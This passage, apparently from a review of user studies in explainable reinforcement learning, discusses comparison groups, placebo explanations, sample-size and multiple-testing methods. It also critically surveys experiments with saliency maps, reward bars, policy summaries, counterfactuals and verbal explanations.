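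Confidence ratings are more informative when researchers collect them for each answer and compare them with accuracy, as Towers and colleagues did. Words such as "very confident" have no agreed numerical meaning, so researchers could instead ask porters for the percentage chance that each prediction is right. If porters say 90 per cent on average and are right 60 per cent of the time, they are overconfident by 30 points. A control group without the bars would show how much of that overconfidence comes from the bars.

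When ratings and scores disagree, developers can use both. A display with high ratings but low scores is dangerous because porters will rely on it without noticing their mistakes, so its developers should withhold it or correct what it leads people to believe. If the ratings are low but the scores are high, the display may only need a better design. People might rate Tambwekar and Gombolay's tree higher if its labels were plainer, but the researchers would have to repeat the prediction test, because new wording can change what people think the car will do.

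## What comparisons and how many participants does a study need?

Students who see the robot's reward bars may predict its turns better than students who don't, even if the information in the bars makes no difference. They may have looked at each fork for longer, or tried harder because they seemed to be getting an explanation. A comparison group rules out such a cause if the cause affects that group too.

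| What the comparison group gets | What it rules out as the cause of a better score |
|---|---|
| No explanation | What people already know or can guess |
| Plain video of the robot | Having watched the robot at work |
| Randomly chosen examples | Having seen examples, however someone chose them |
| A placebo explanation | Having something that looks like an explanation |
| A rival method with equal time and information | Extra time or facts that another display could also supply |

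### No explanation, plain video and random clips

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a no-explanation condition, to check whether people score close to chance or favour certain answers. They say a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes serve as this condition. The next-action text in the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues can therefore serve as a rough baseline for the other three methods.

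The comparison group should get everything except the explanation. If one group sees reward bars over footage of the robot and the other sees neither, any benefit from the footage may be wrongly attributed to the bars. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* avoided this by randomly assigning people to four groups, two with reward bars and two without. Within each pair, one group saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and the other saw states the agent met often. Every participant therefore contributed to both the comparison of bars with no bars and the comparison of the two ways of choosing states. However, the groups with bars saw still images, while the groups without them saw short videos. Any advantage for the bars arose despite the missing motion, but if the groups with bars had done worse, either the bars or the still images could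 have been the cause.

Footage can also contain clues unrelated to the explanation. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) removed the points, lives, level and remaining moves from its game videos so that viewers could not use them to judge the agent.

When an algorithm chooses which clips of an agent to show, the comparison group needs clips chosen at random. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed every participant ten clips of an agent in a small grid of rooms. One group saw random clips, and another saw moments when the agent was most certain of its action. For the new method, the third group saw the agent continue from varied places that a separate exploration program had led it to. Participants then tried to recognise the agent's behaviour when it started in a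 different room, and to predict whether it would succeed from there. The third group did better than the others on one of the two tasks.

This test favoured the new method because Frost and colleagues expected the other clips to reveal little about the unfamiliar room. They also chose from the new clips at random, so the study supports showing the agent in more varied places but does not test a better way of selecting clips. A single random set can be unusually good or bad, so it is safer to draw several sets and divide them among participants.

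### A placebo explanation

A placebo explanation for the delivery robot might be "I turned left because left was the better route." It looks like a reason but tells the user nothing beyond the fact that the robot turned left.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* tested such explanations with chess puzzles on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In up to ten practice puzzles, an AI assistant recommended a move whenever the participant made a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. The placebo group also read sentences such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third group read "actionable" explanations, which contained new information, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five more puzzles without explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so the experiment tests the value of a placebo control rather than an XRL method.

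The score for each puzzle rewarded speed and few moves:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves}\times\text{seconds}}}$$

Each puzzle required two correct moves, so someone who made no mistakes would score 0.129 if they took 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48.

| Group | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

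During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.024). If the study had included only those two groups and no later test, researchers might have concluded that uninformative explanations teach people chess. In the later test, the only significant difference was between the actionable and placebo groups (also p = 0.024). The actionable group's lead over the group without explanations was not significant, so the study doesn't establish that actionable explanations were better than none.

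The groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50), their satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.85) or their ratings of the explanations' explanatory power (p = 0.21). But only 29 to 35 people per group answered these questions, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The test scores have further weaknesses. The researchers discarded attempts that were unfinished, took over five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which left 208 of 371 attempts, from 70 people. They removed about 44 per cent in every group, which is reassuring, but if an explanation prevented such failures, the scores would not reflect that benefit. They also appear to have analysed attempts instead of people. During practice, the screen blurred around each new explanation, which interrupted only the groups that had explanations and may have annoyed them.

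The same team, Shymanski and colleagues, improved on this in a later study of when to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They assigned 63 people to each group and analysed one average error per person. In the test, people missed the best claiming age by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebo explanations and 2.87 after no explanation. The actionable group again did significantly better than the placebo group (p = 0.0025).

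The researchers also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is smaller than a limit they chose. This matters because a non-significant difference may just mean the study was too small. Errors in the placebo group and the group without explanations were equivalent to within half a year. Satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale after placebo and actionable explanations. For satisfaction with the practice and the explanations' perceived power, the two kinds of explanation were neither significantly different nor demonstrably equivalent.

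A placebo explanation should be uninformative but not off-putting. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If the comparison group saw reward bars from the wrong fork, for example, the real bars might do better only because the false ones had confused people. Shymanski and colleagues likewise consider random or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline.

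The introduction to the study can also act as a placebo. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites research in which verbal information alone produced placebo effects. Researchers should therefore introduce every condition in the same words and avoid telling one group that it is using the "advanced explanation system".

### A rival method on equal terms

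In Saulières's survey, 55 of 238 papers compared their explanations with those of another XRL method, but such a comparison is useful only if it is fair. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) criticizes studies that asked people to choose between the new explanation and one that was clearly worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors.

The text that Mishra and colleagues compared with PolicyExplainer had a similar problem, since some students gave up on it. Those who finished took an average of 98, 87 and 56 seconds on the three tasks, compared with 40, 59 and 56 seconds with the visual interface. The study showed that this text was hard to use, but a shorter text might have done as well as the visual interface.

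*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) chose a comparison method partly because it required a similar amount of analysis from the user. Amitai and Amir let people in both conditions replay the videos as often as they liked. One group could still spend longer than the other, so researchers should also record how much time each group spends. Huber and colleagues did this and found little difference in time between their conditions.

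Giving participants equal time can conflict with giving them equal information. If the bars take twenty seconds to read and the caption "lobby crowded" takes two, giving both groups twenty seconds leaves the caption group with eighteen seconds to spare. The time limit should match what the intended users have on the job. If porters have five seconds to override a turn, they should have five seconds in the experiment, whichever display they see.

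### Judging whether an update helped

Developers may retrain a robot after porters complain, and the new policy can be worse than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested which demonstrations help people notice when this happens. The agent crossed a small grid, collecting coloured balls worth 4, 2 or −2 points and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections.

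Solomon and colleagues recruited 308 people online and analysed 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. Participants were in one of four conditions:

- *Control* (69 people): a notice that the agent had been updated.
- *Same board* (62): the old and new policies side by side on the board the participant had just corrected.
- *Random board* (76): the two policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
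- *Contrast* (73): the two policies on the board where their scores differed most.

A choice was correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across the 18 boards. When an update had made the agent worse, 72.7 per cent of choices were correct in the contrast condition and 42.0 per cent in the same-board condition. Many people who saw only the familiar board accepted a harmful update, perhaps because their corrections had worked there. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations did not differ significantly between conditions, averaging 4.98 in the same-board condition, 4.90 in the contrast condition and 4.61 in the random-board condition.

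The result is relevant to anyone who supervises a learning agent, but it has three limits. First, the control group made no choices, because the system adopted every update automatically. The group's 65 per cent "accuracy" is therefore the share of updates that were improvements. It doesn't show how people would choose if they were notified of each update and could reject it. The final agents are hard to compare for the same reason. They averaged 9.77 points in the contrast condition and 8.11 in the control condition.

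Another limit is that the system chose the contrast boards using the true score, which is the number of points each policy would earn by the user's standards. It showed the board with the largest gap between the two policies. The better policy overall will often win on that board too, so the demonstration partly reveals which policy is better. A system with access to this score could also reject harmful updates without asking anyone. In an office building, developers usually don't have a reliable score for what the porters want. A more realistic test would choose boards on which the two policies act most differently, regardless of which earns more.

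The third limit is that the statistical analysis appears to have counted repeated choices by the same person as if they came from different people. Solomon and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other. Its result, U, is the number of pairs in which one group's value is higher, with ties counting as half. With one observation per person, groups of 62 and 73 form 62 × 73 = 4,526 pairs, so U can't be higher than 4,526, but the reported U for overall accuracy was 24,771. For harmful updates, U was 3,472, which exactly fits 56 correct choices out of 77 in the contrast condition and 29 out of 69 in the same-board condition. Both conditions had fewer people than choices.

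This makes the p-values too small. The gap for harmful updates would probably remain significant in a correct analysis. If each person had made two such choices and always got both right or both wrong, the p-value would rise from 0.0002 to about 0.008. The overall advantage over the same-board condition, with a reported p-value of 0.003, is less likely to remain significant.

At the end, participants also made a single choice about whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. People in the contrast condition chose the agent significantly more often than those in the random-board condition (p = 0.02), but the differences from the same-board condition (p = 0.068) and the control group (p = 0.078) were not significant. These p-values come from one-sided tests, so they are roughly half what two-sided tests would give.

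### One person, many answers

If 63 students each predict ten turns, the researchers have 630 answers but still only 63 students. A student who misunderstands the bars will probably get several turns wrong for the same reason. A standard formula estimates how many independent answers the data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here N is the total number of answers, m is the number per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). With ρ at 0.2, the 630 answers carry as much information as 630/2.8 = 225 independent ones.

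The simplest solution is to calculate one score per person and compare those scores, as Shymanski and colleagues did. Another is to use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the explanation while accounting for differences in people's skill at the task and in the difficulty of the questions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used such models for this reason in a study outside reinforcement learning.

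The test states and agents are samples too. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) points out that researchers usually want a finding to hold for similar material as well as similar people, and that recruiting more people doesn't make up for having too little material. Towers and colleagues used 20 game states but trained only one agent per goal. Another agent with the same reward might learn different habits, and its goal might be easier or harder to recognise. Adding participants can give more precise evidence about the agents tested but very little about others. Researchers can train several agents with the same reward and divide them among participants.

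### How many people?

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two equal groups with one score per person, the usual approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

Here n is the number of people in each group and d is the effect size, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5 per cent limit on false positives in a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent *power*, an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the true effect size is d. For d = 0.5, the formula gives 2 × 7.84/0.25 = 62.7, which rounds up to 63 people per group.

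The table assumes that students predict ten turns and that their scores have a standard deviation of 2.

| Extra correct predictions out of ten | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 392 |

A study with 30 people per group would have only about an even chance of detecting a gain of one correct prediction, so the bars might still be useful even if the study found no gain.

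The value of d should be the smallest improvement worth having. If porters need an hour to learn the bars, their manager may decide that anything below one extra correct prediction isn't worth the training. Comparing an explanation with a good alternative usually takes more people than comparing it with no explanation, because the difference is likely to be smaller. If the bars add 1.0 correct prediction over video alone and a caption adds 0.4, the difference between the bars and the caption is 0.6. Detecting it takes 175 people per group, compared with 63 for the bars against video alone.

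A study needs fewer people when everyone tries both displays. If people's scores on the two displays correlate at 0.5, a study with about 32 people could detect d = 0.5, compared with 126 split between two groups. But someone who has learned from the bars that the robot avoids crowds will still know it when they try the caption. *CoAX* (2026), a study of how people understand AI explanations, avoided this by giving each participant only one type of explanation. Towers and colleagues showed everyone all four methods in random order, which spreads such learning across the methods but doesn't remove it.

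Studies with more than two groups need their own sample-size calculation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) planned three conditions for each type of explanation and calculated that it needed 53 people per condition. That number gives 80 per cent power to detect some difference among the three conditions, but not necessarily to show which one is best.

Few researchers report such a calculation. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and found that 88 per cent gave no reason for their sample size. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis. Peters and Carman accept that a small exploratory study may not need one, but only 11 of the 220 described themselves as preliminary or exploratory. Researchers who run interviews can justify their sample size by continuing until further participants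 raise no new points, but none of the 27 qualitative studies gave any justification.

### Many tests and one plan

A test at the 5 per cent level has a 1 in 20 chance of finding an effect when none exists. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64 per cent. An XRL study can exceed 20 tests by comparing each pair of four displays on accuracy, speed, trust and satisfaction.

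Holm's correction limits the risk of false positives from running several tests by setting a stricter limit for the smallest p-values. With three tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, the next below 0.025, and the largest below 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) applied it in experiments that used language models as stand-ins for readers.

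Solomon and colleagues reported that people in the same-board condition gave higher ratings for seeing how their feedback had changed the agent than people in the contrast or random-board conditions (p = 0.042 for both comparisons). Neither result would be significant under Holm's correction for just those two tests, which requires the smaller p-value to be below 0.025.

The choice of measure can also change the result. In the Social Security study, the actionable group did not differ significantly from the group without explanations in years of error (p = 0.073), but it earned significantly larger bonuses (p = 0.036). Both measures came from the same answers, but the bonus fell by a quarter for each year of error, so all errors of four years or more counted the same toward it. Researchers who pick a measure after seeing the data could report whichever result they prefer.

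Preregistration prevents this by recording the main measure, test and exclusions before data collection. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking an AI's answers, preregistered one primary test for each hypothesis, a mixed-effects model as a secondary analysis, and the conditions for switching to a simpler model. The researchers could still explore the data afterwards, but readers would know which tests they had planned. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a software framework for studies of explanations, includes preregistration in its design checklist, along with the target population and the inclusion criteria.

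### Who stays in the study?

Online participants may click through without reading. Attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, catch some of them. The *Explanation Navigator* study used two such questions to exclude 4 of 320 people. Towers and colleagues had no such checks in their survey and said they would add them if they ran it again.

Comprehension tests can remove far more people. *CoAX* excluded 165 people and kept 335, so its results apply to the two-thirds who understood the tutorial. Such exclusions may suit a study of a display for porters, who will be trained, but not one for visitors, who will meet the robot in a corridor without any test of their understanding. In the *CausalXRL* study, participants had three attempts at the quiz, and all passed on the first.

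Researchers should exclude people before assigning them to a condition, or by a rule that the explanation can't affect. Suppose a fifth of the students with reward bars fail a quiz about the bars and are excluded, while everyone in the video group stays. The remaining students with bars may do better only because the weakest have gone. Researchers can check for this by also comparing the groups with everyone originally assigned to them included.

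*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) recommends that researchers report how many people were in each group, how they recruited and paid them, what each group saw, and exactly which tests they ran. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* found 128 papers that had tested their explanations on people, and 13 of them did not even report how many people took part.

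The wording of the conclusion also matters. Peters and Carman found that 68 per cent of the studies they reviewed had conclusions about "people" or "users" in general, and most of those studies included no justification of their sample size. Of the 152 studies whose participants were presented as lay users, 107 gave no sign that participants were asked about a technical background, which is known to affect how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman suggest using the past tense and naming the group studied. After a study with 126 students, for example, the robot's developers could write that "students who saw the bars predicted more of this robot's turns".

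## Do explanations help lay people predict and understand an agent?

Explanations sometimes help lay people, mostly when the explanation contains something close to the answers they are tested on. The evidence comes from about a dozen experiments, nearly all of which used small games and recruited students or online workers with little or no training in machine learning.

### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

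Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first described their experiment in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* and gave the fullest account of it in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Both papers report on the same 124 participants, so they count as one piece of evidence.

The participants were students at Oregon State University. None majored in computer science or had taken a course in AI, but about half studied engineering and 78 per cent had played strategy games for at least ten hours. Each spent about two hours in a laboratory with an agent that controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quarters. At each of 14 decision points, the tank had to attack an object in one quarter. It gained points for damage to enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its allies.

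Participants first predicted the target and gave their reasons, then saw what the agent did. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation of the move through saliency maps, reward bars or both, while the control group saw no explanation. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). The published figures imply a gap of about 23 points (an effect size of about 0.74) on a scale where 100 means someone mentioned all four basic ideas. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over the control group.

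Each explanation may have helped a little by itself, so the data don't show that people need both. Anderson and colleagues also compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and the bars helped (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps came close to significance (p = 0.086). These results correspond to effect sizes of about 0.46 and 0.31, which add up to roughly the effect of the combination. With about 31 people per group, a comparison of two groups had less than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.46.

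Much of the benefit from reward bars also came from a single idea, that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. Mentioning it earned 25 points, so it accounts for about 10 of the roughly 14 points by which people with bars outscored people without them. The tutorial had described the bars as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", which comes close to telling people one of the four answers. Eight people with bars noticed that the agent overestimated the harm it would do to its allies. This is better evidence of understanding, because nobody had told them about the error.

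Saliency maps may have helped people notice that the agent behaved recklessly when it was about to die, but the result could easily be due to chance. Ten of the 15 people who mentioned this behavior had seen the maps, compared with about half of all participants.

### Better descriptions without better predictions

No group became better at predicting the agent's target over the 14 decisions. Each group, including the control, was the most accurate at several decision points. At three points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, and a control participant predicted this for that reason. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the difference between friends and enemies, and the enemies' health, and chose the wrong target.

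Reward bars did seem to help when the map contained an enemy tank. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank to save a friendly city, but it ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy. Someone who had studied the bars could notice that none of the agent's six reward types concerned enemy tanks. The two groups with bars were the most accurate at all three decision points with tanks. Even so, 77 per cent of all participants predicted wrongly at one of them.

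The bars also changed where people looked for an answer. Many participants predicted the next move by imagining what its bars would look like, and those who had only the bars mentioned the current state of the game significantly less often than any other group. Anderson and colleagues suggest that this group may have spent too much of their limited time on the bars. A porter could similarly spend too much time studying the robot's panel and too little watching the lobby.

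People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported more mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007, effect size 0.54). This comparison leaves out the control group, so it doesn't show how much effort the explanations added to the task. People who saw both explanations also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict. But they had four rows of saliency maps to read, while the maps-only group had one, so some of the overload may have come from the extra maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

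### Choosing what people see

In the strategy game, everyone watched the same 14 decisions. When a policy makes thousands of decisions, researchers have to choose which ones to show, and that choice can matter more than anything they add to the images. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* with 133 people on Mechanical Turk and three Pac-Man agents that had learned from different rewards.

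Participants watched a video with five clips of each agent. Two groups saw clips chosen by a version of HIGHLIGHTS that avoids similar scenes, and two saw clips drawn at random from the agent's play, with ten random selections divided among participants. One group in each pair saw the clips with a green saliency map overlaid. The researchers also had to adjust HIGHLIGHTS to score each state by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, rather than the best and worst. The Pac-Man agents had nine actions, some almost interchangeable, and the value of the worst action was often meaningless because the agent had hardly tried it.

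Participants picked up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They then chose the better agent in each of three pairs. Without saliency maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS clips averaged 2.5 points for the objects, compared with 1.5 for people who saw random clips (p = 0.008). They also chose the better agent in 2.1 of the three pairs on average, compared with 1.63 (p = 0.014). Guessing would get 1.5 pairs right on average, so the random clips had taught people very little about which agent played better. Among people with saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS raised the object score from 0.73 to 2.55, but correct choices between agents rose only from 65 to 71 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

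Saliency maps didn't significantly improve any score. Huber and colleagues point to two encouraging results that narrowly missed significance. The maps raised the share of correct choices from 54 to 65 per cent among people who saw random clips (p = 0.062), and improved written descriptions of the agents' strategies among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips (p = 0.088). But the tests appear to be one-sided, meaning they could detect only improvement, and two-sided tests would roughly double these p-values.

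A one-sided test for improvement can also hide harm. Adding saliency maps to the random clips cut the average object score from 1.5 to 0.73. The test gave p = 0.965, which corresponds to about 0.07 in a two-sided test. The evidence that the maps made people worse at this task is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence for either benefit.

Many participants seem to have ignored the maps. On average, fewer than one in three justifications for an object choice mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer did when people were choosing between agents. In pilot studies, some people misread the highlighting, thinking an agent was good because its attention was spread over a large area, when it hadn't yet learned what was important. Huber and colleagues note that a saliency map for an image classifier only requires the viewer to recognise an object. With a reinforcement learning agent,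 the viewer also has to work out how attention to that object affects the agent's behaviour over time.

Other studies also found that well-chosen clips help people. Amir and Amir, who invented HIGHLIGHTS, had already run two experiments, with 40 and 48 people, in which participants compared Ms. Pac-Man agents of different quality. People chose the better agent significantly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or the first clips from the agent's run. Huber and colleagues also describe studies of summaries that used similar ways of choosing states. In one, the summaries helped people identify where an agent needed more training, and in another they helped people decide whether to trust it in particular situations.

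Choosing important states can still give viewers a bad impression of an agent, as the untypical clip of the best frog did in Amitai and Amir's experiment. A summary of five clips contains few others that could correct that impression.

### Summaries with reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon et al., 2023) also compared HIGHLIGHTS with frequently visited states, but added reward bars instead of saliency maps. In two experiments, participants had to identify an agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to one type of reward than another.

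Both methods helped, but reward bars were generally more useful than a better choice of states. HIGHLIGHTS added to people's understanding when the agent's preferences differed only slightly.

This fits the results from the strategy game, where the bars also helped people say what the agent was trying to achieve. In both cases, the bars show the quantities people were asked about. If the delivery robot's bars consistently show a large collision penalty and a small delivery bonus, a visitor can say that the robot prioritizes avoiding collisions but may still be unable to predict which way it will turn at the next fork.

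### Counterfactual states

The GANterfactual-RL experiment tested whether altered game screens help people identify the strategies of Pac-Man agents. One group saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals, which are realistic game screens altered so that the agent would act differently. Another group saw counterfactuals from an older method by Olson and colleagues.

People who saw the new counterfactual pictures identified the agents' strategies best. The no-explanation group barely did better than guessing, so the pictures seem to have supplied information that the agents' actions alone didn't. But understanding the strategies did not help people choose the right agent for a given purpose.

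A counterfactual state can look similar to the present one but be hard to reach. Suppose the robot would turn right if it were one metre further along, on the other side of a wall. The two positions look almost identical on a floor plan, but the robot may have to go around the whole floor to get from one to the other. Gajcin and Dusparic designed RACCER (2023) to avoid such examples. It searches the agent's possible future paths for states that are easy to reach and in which the desired outcome is likely, even when chance affects what happens.

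In the RACCER user study, people who saw RACCER's counterfactuals understood the agent's behaviour better than people who saw counterfactuals from an existing approach. This supports taking time and chance into account when choosing a counterfactual. The study had no group that saw no explanations, so it doesn't show how much either kind of counterfactual helps.

### Reasons in words

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* tested written explanations that compare the agent's route with the one the user expected. During the agent's training, extra models learn how strongly each source of reward affects each part of the environment. The system uses these models to explain, for example, that the lower route passes through an area influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that the upper route feels safer.

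The experiment had 81 online participants in four groups of about 20. They watched an agent that could go up or down in a small grid to reach a green square, and predicted its direction three times. The researchers decided which coloured object was dangerous only after the first prediction, so that everyone got it wrong and had something to learn. All participants then saw the agent's actual choice. Three groups also saw an explanation, which was the sentence, a heat map of expected rewards, or the average expected rewards of the two routes. The score was the number of correct predictions out of the next two, which used new layouts with the same dangerous object.

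With the sentences, 86 per cent of participants got both predictions right, compared with 67 per cent for the average rewards, 63 per cent for the heat map and 55 per cent without an explanation. Guessing would give 25 per cent. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant. These two groups were very small, with 18 out of 21 people getting both predictions right with the sentences and 11 out of 20 without an explanation. The difference would not have been significant if one more person in the sentence group had made a mistake.

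The task was fair because participants had to apply what they had learned to a new layout. But they needed to learn little more than which object to avoid. A caption such as "the agent avoids blue squares" might have worked equally well, but the study did not test one. The paper also applies the method to a more complex game with 15 sources of reward, but for that game it reports only computed tests of faithfulness, not results from people.

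Madumal and colleagues tested another form of verbal reasons, causal explanations, with StarCraft II. According to Anderson and colleagues, the online study had 120 participants, and the causal explanations did significantly better than the baselines. This suggests that verbal reasons can also help in a richer game, although participants chose from a short list of possible actions.

### When the explanation contains the answer

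When several robots work together, their joint policy is harder to watch than a single agent's because the important events may happen in different places. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) summarises such a policy as a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each step in the mission. A reader can see, for example, that two robots rescue a victim together before one of them puts out a fire.

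The 116 participants, recruited through university mailing lists, each tried both the chart and an animation of the same sequence of events. On average, they answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. A typical question asked which robots were needed to remove an obstacle. A reader of the chart only has to find the obstacle and see which rows it appears in, whereas a viewer of the animation has to notice and remember which robots were there.

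The same people also read answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" An earlier method, adapted from work with one robot, tended to include irrelevant facts and omit that the drone needs a partner. Boggess and colleagues added a filter that keeps only the relevant robots and conditions. Participants averaged 5.2 correct answers out of 6 with the filtered text and 2.3 with the unfiltered text. If all the questions had the same format as the published samples, four offered two options and two offered six, so guessing would also average about 2.3. The unfiltered text therefore apparently didn't help on this test, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

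The statistical tests appear to have counted every answer as if it came from a different person, but gaps this large would very probably still be significant in a correct analysis. A more important limit is that participants were instructed to answer "based on the explanation", so the questions tested whether the text or chart contained the required fact and whether people could find it. That is useful to know about a mission plan that people will have in front of them, but it doesn't show that they could predict what the robots would do after putting the chart away.

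*ReShap* provides an even narrower test. The method imitates a policy with a simpler model, and 50 participants used one of its decision trees to work out the agent's action in four Ms. Pac-Man states. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the tree improved anyone's understanding.

The tree's conditions also have no meaning in the game. A neural network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and each condition tests one of them, for example whether number 13 is at most 0.81. Someone who has never seen Pac-Man could follow the branches correctly, and an expert player couldn't tell whether the rule was sensible. The paper acknowledges this loss of meaning.

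Two details weaken the link between the participants' answers and the policy. The published trees have at most three levels for readability, but the scores for how well the tree plays come from the full version. The four test questions list values only for numbers 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree starts with number 13, so participants may have used a different tree.

### The experiments side by side

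| Study | Comparison | Task | Effect | No-explanation control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither | Describe the agent and predict its target | Both together improved descriptions; predictions were mixed | Yes |
| Huber and colleagues | HIGHLIGHTS or random clips, with or without saliency maps | Pick important objects and choose the better agent | HIGHLIGHTS helped; saliency maps brought no significant gain | No, random clips instead |
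| Septon and colleagues | HIGHLIGHTS or frequent states, with or without reward bars | Identify the agent's priorities | Both helped, reward bars generally more | No, frequent states instead |
| GANterfactual-RL | New counterfactuals, older ones or none | Identify strategies and choose an agent | Best at strategies; no better choices | Yes |
| RACCER | Two ways of choosing counterfactuals | Understand the agent's behaviour | Better than an existing approach | No |
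| *Experiential Explanations* | Sentences, heat map, average rewards or none | Predict the agent's route twice | 86% got both right, against 55% with none | Yes |
| Boggess and colleagues | Chart or animation; filtered or unfiltered text | Answer questions about a team of robots | 1.8 against 0.9 out of 2; 5.2 against 2.3 out of 6 | No |
| *ReShap* | None | Follow a decision tree | No comparison possible | No |

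### Why the results differ

The effects are largest when people are tested on information the explanation displays. The robot chart lists who cooperates with whom, and the questions were about cooperation. Reward bars show how much each type of reward counts, and they work best when people have to name an agent's priorities. Predicting the agent's next target in the strategy game was harder, because participants had to estimate the bars for a state they hadn't seen explained.

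This may also explain part of why saliency maps have done poorly. In the Pac-Man study, people with the maps were more likely to write, correctly, that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, but the score for picking objects barely reflected this. A fairer test might have people judge which change to the screen would affect the agent most. Even people who did well on that test would still have to work out the agent's goal and what it will do next.

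Explanations that show behaviour over time save people some of that work. A clip of Pac-Man chasing a ghost shows the choice and its consequence together, so viewers can draw on their long experience of guessing what others are trying to do. This may be why people in the goal-identification experiment by Towers and colleagues did much better with videos than with saliency maps. Experiential sentences also describe what lies along a route, but they don't show it.

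The simplicity of the games can make explanations look either more or less useful. In a grid with one danger and two routes, a sentence can state nearly the whole rule, which makes the explanation look powerful. But people can also learn a simple rule by watching, which may leave little to explain, as at the easiest decision points in the strategy game. A complex policy leaves more to explain but requires longer explanations. The strategy game needed 24 reward bars even with only four possible targets and six types of reward, and Anderson and colleagues say they don't know whether their results would hold with many more actions.

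### Which results have been repeated?

Behaviour summaries have the most support. At least four sets of experiments, covering several tasks and agents, favour choosing important states over random or common ones. However, Ofra Amir, who co-invented HIGHLIGHTS, co-authored most of them. Other teams tested similar selection rules rather than HIGHLIGHTS itself, and Pac-Man appears far more often than any other environment.

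Two separate teams found evidence that reward bars help people describe an agent's aims or priorities. Neither result shows that the bars generally help people predict the agent's next action.

Studies have repeatedly found that saliency maps help lay people little. The maps brought no reliable benefit in the Pac-Man study or in the strategy game, where the improvement in descriptions was nearly significant. Huber and colleagues cite an earlier prediction experiment by Iyer and colleagues that also found no clear advantage. In the study by Towers and colleagues, people using the maps did no better than chance.

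The evidence for each of the other new methods comes from a single study by its inventors. Participants given GANterfactual-RL or the experiential sentences did better than a group without explanations, while RACCER and the robot charts have only been shown to outperform another explanation. *ReShap* was not compared with anything, but Tambwekar and Gombolay provide better evidence for decision trees in general. Their participants predicted a car's actions more accurately with a tree than with text.

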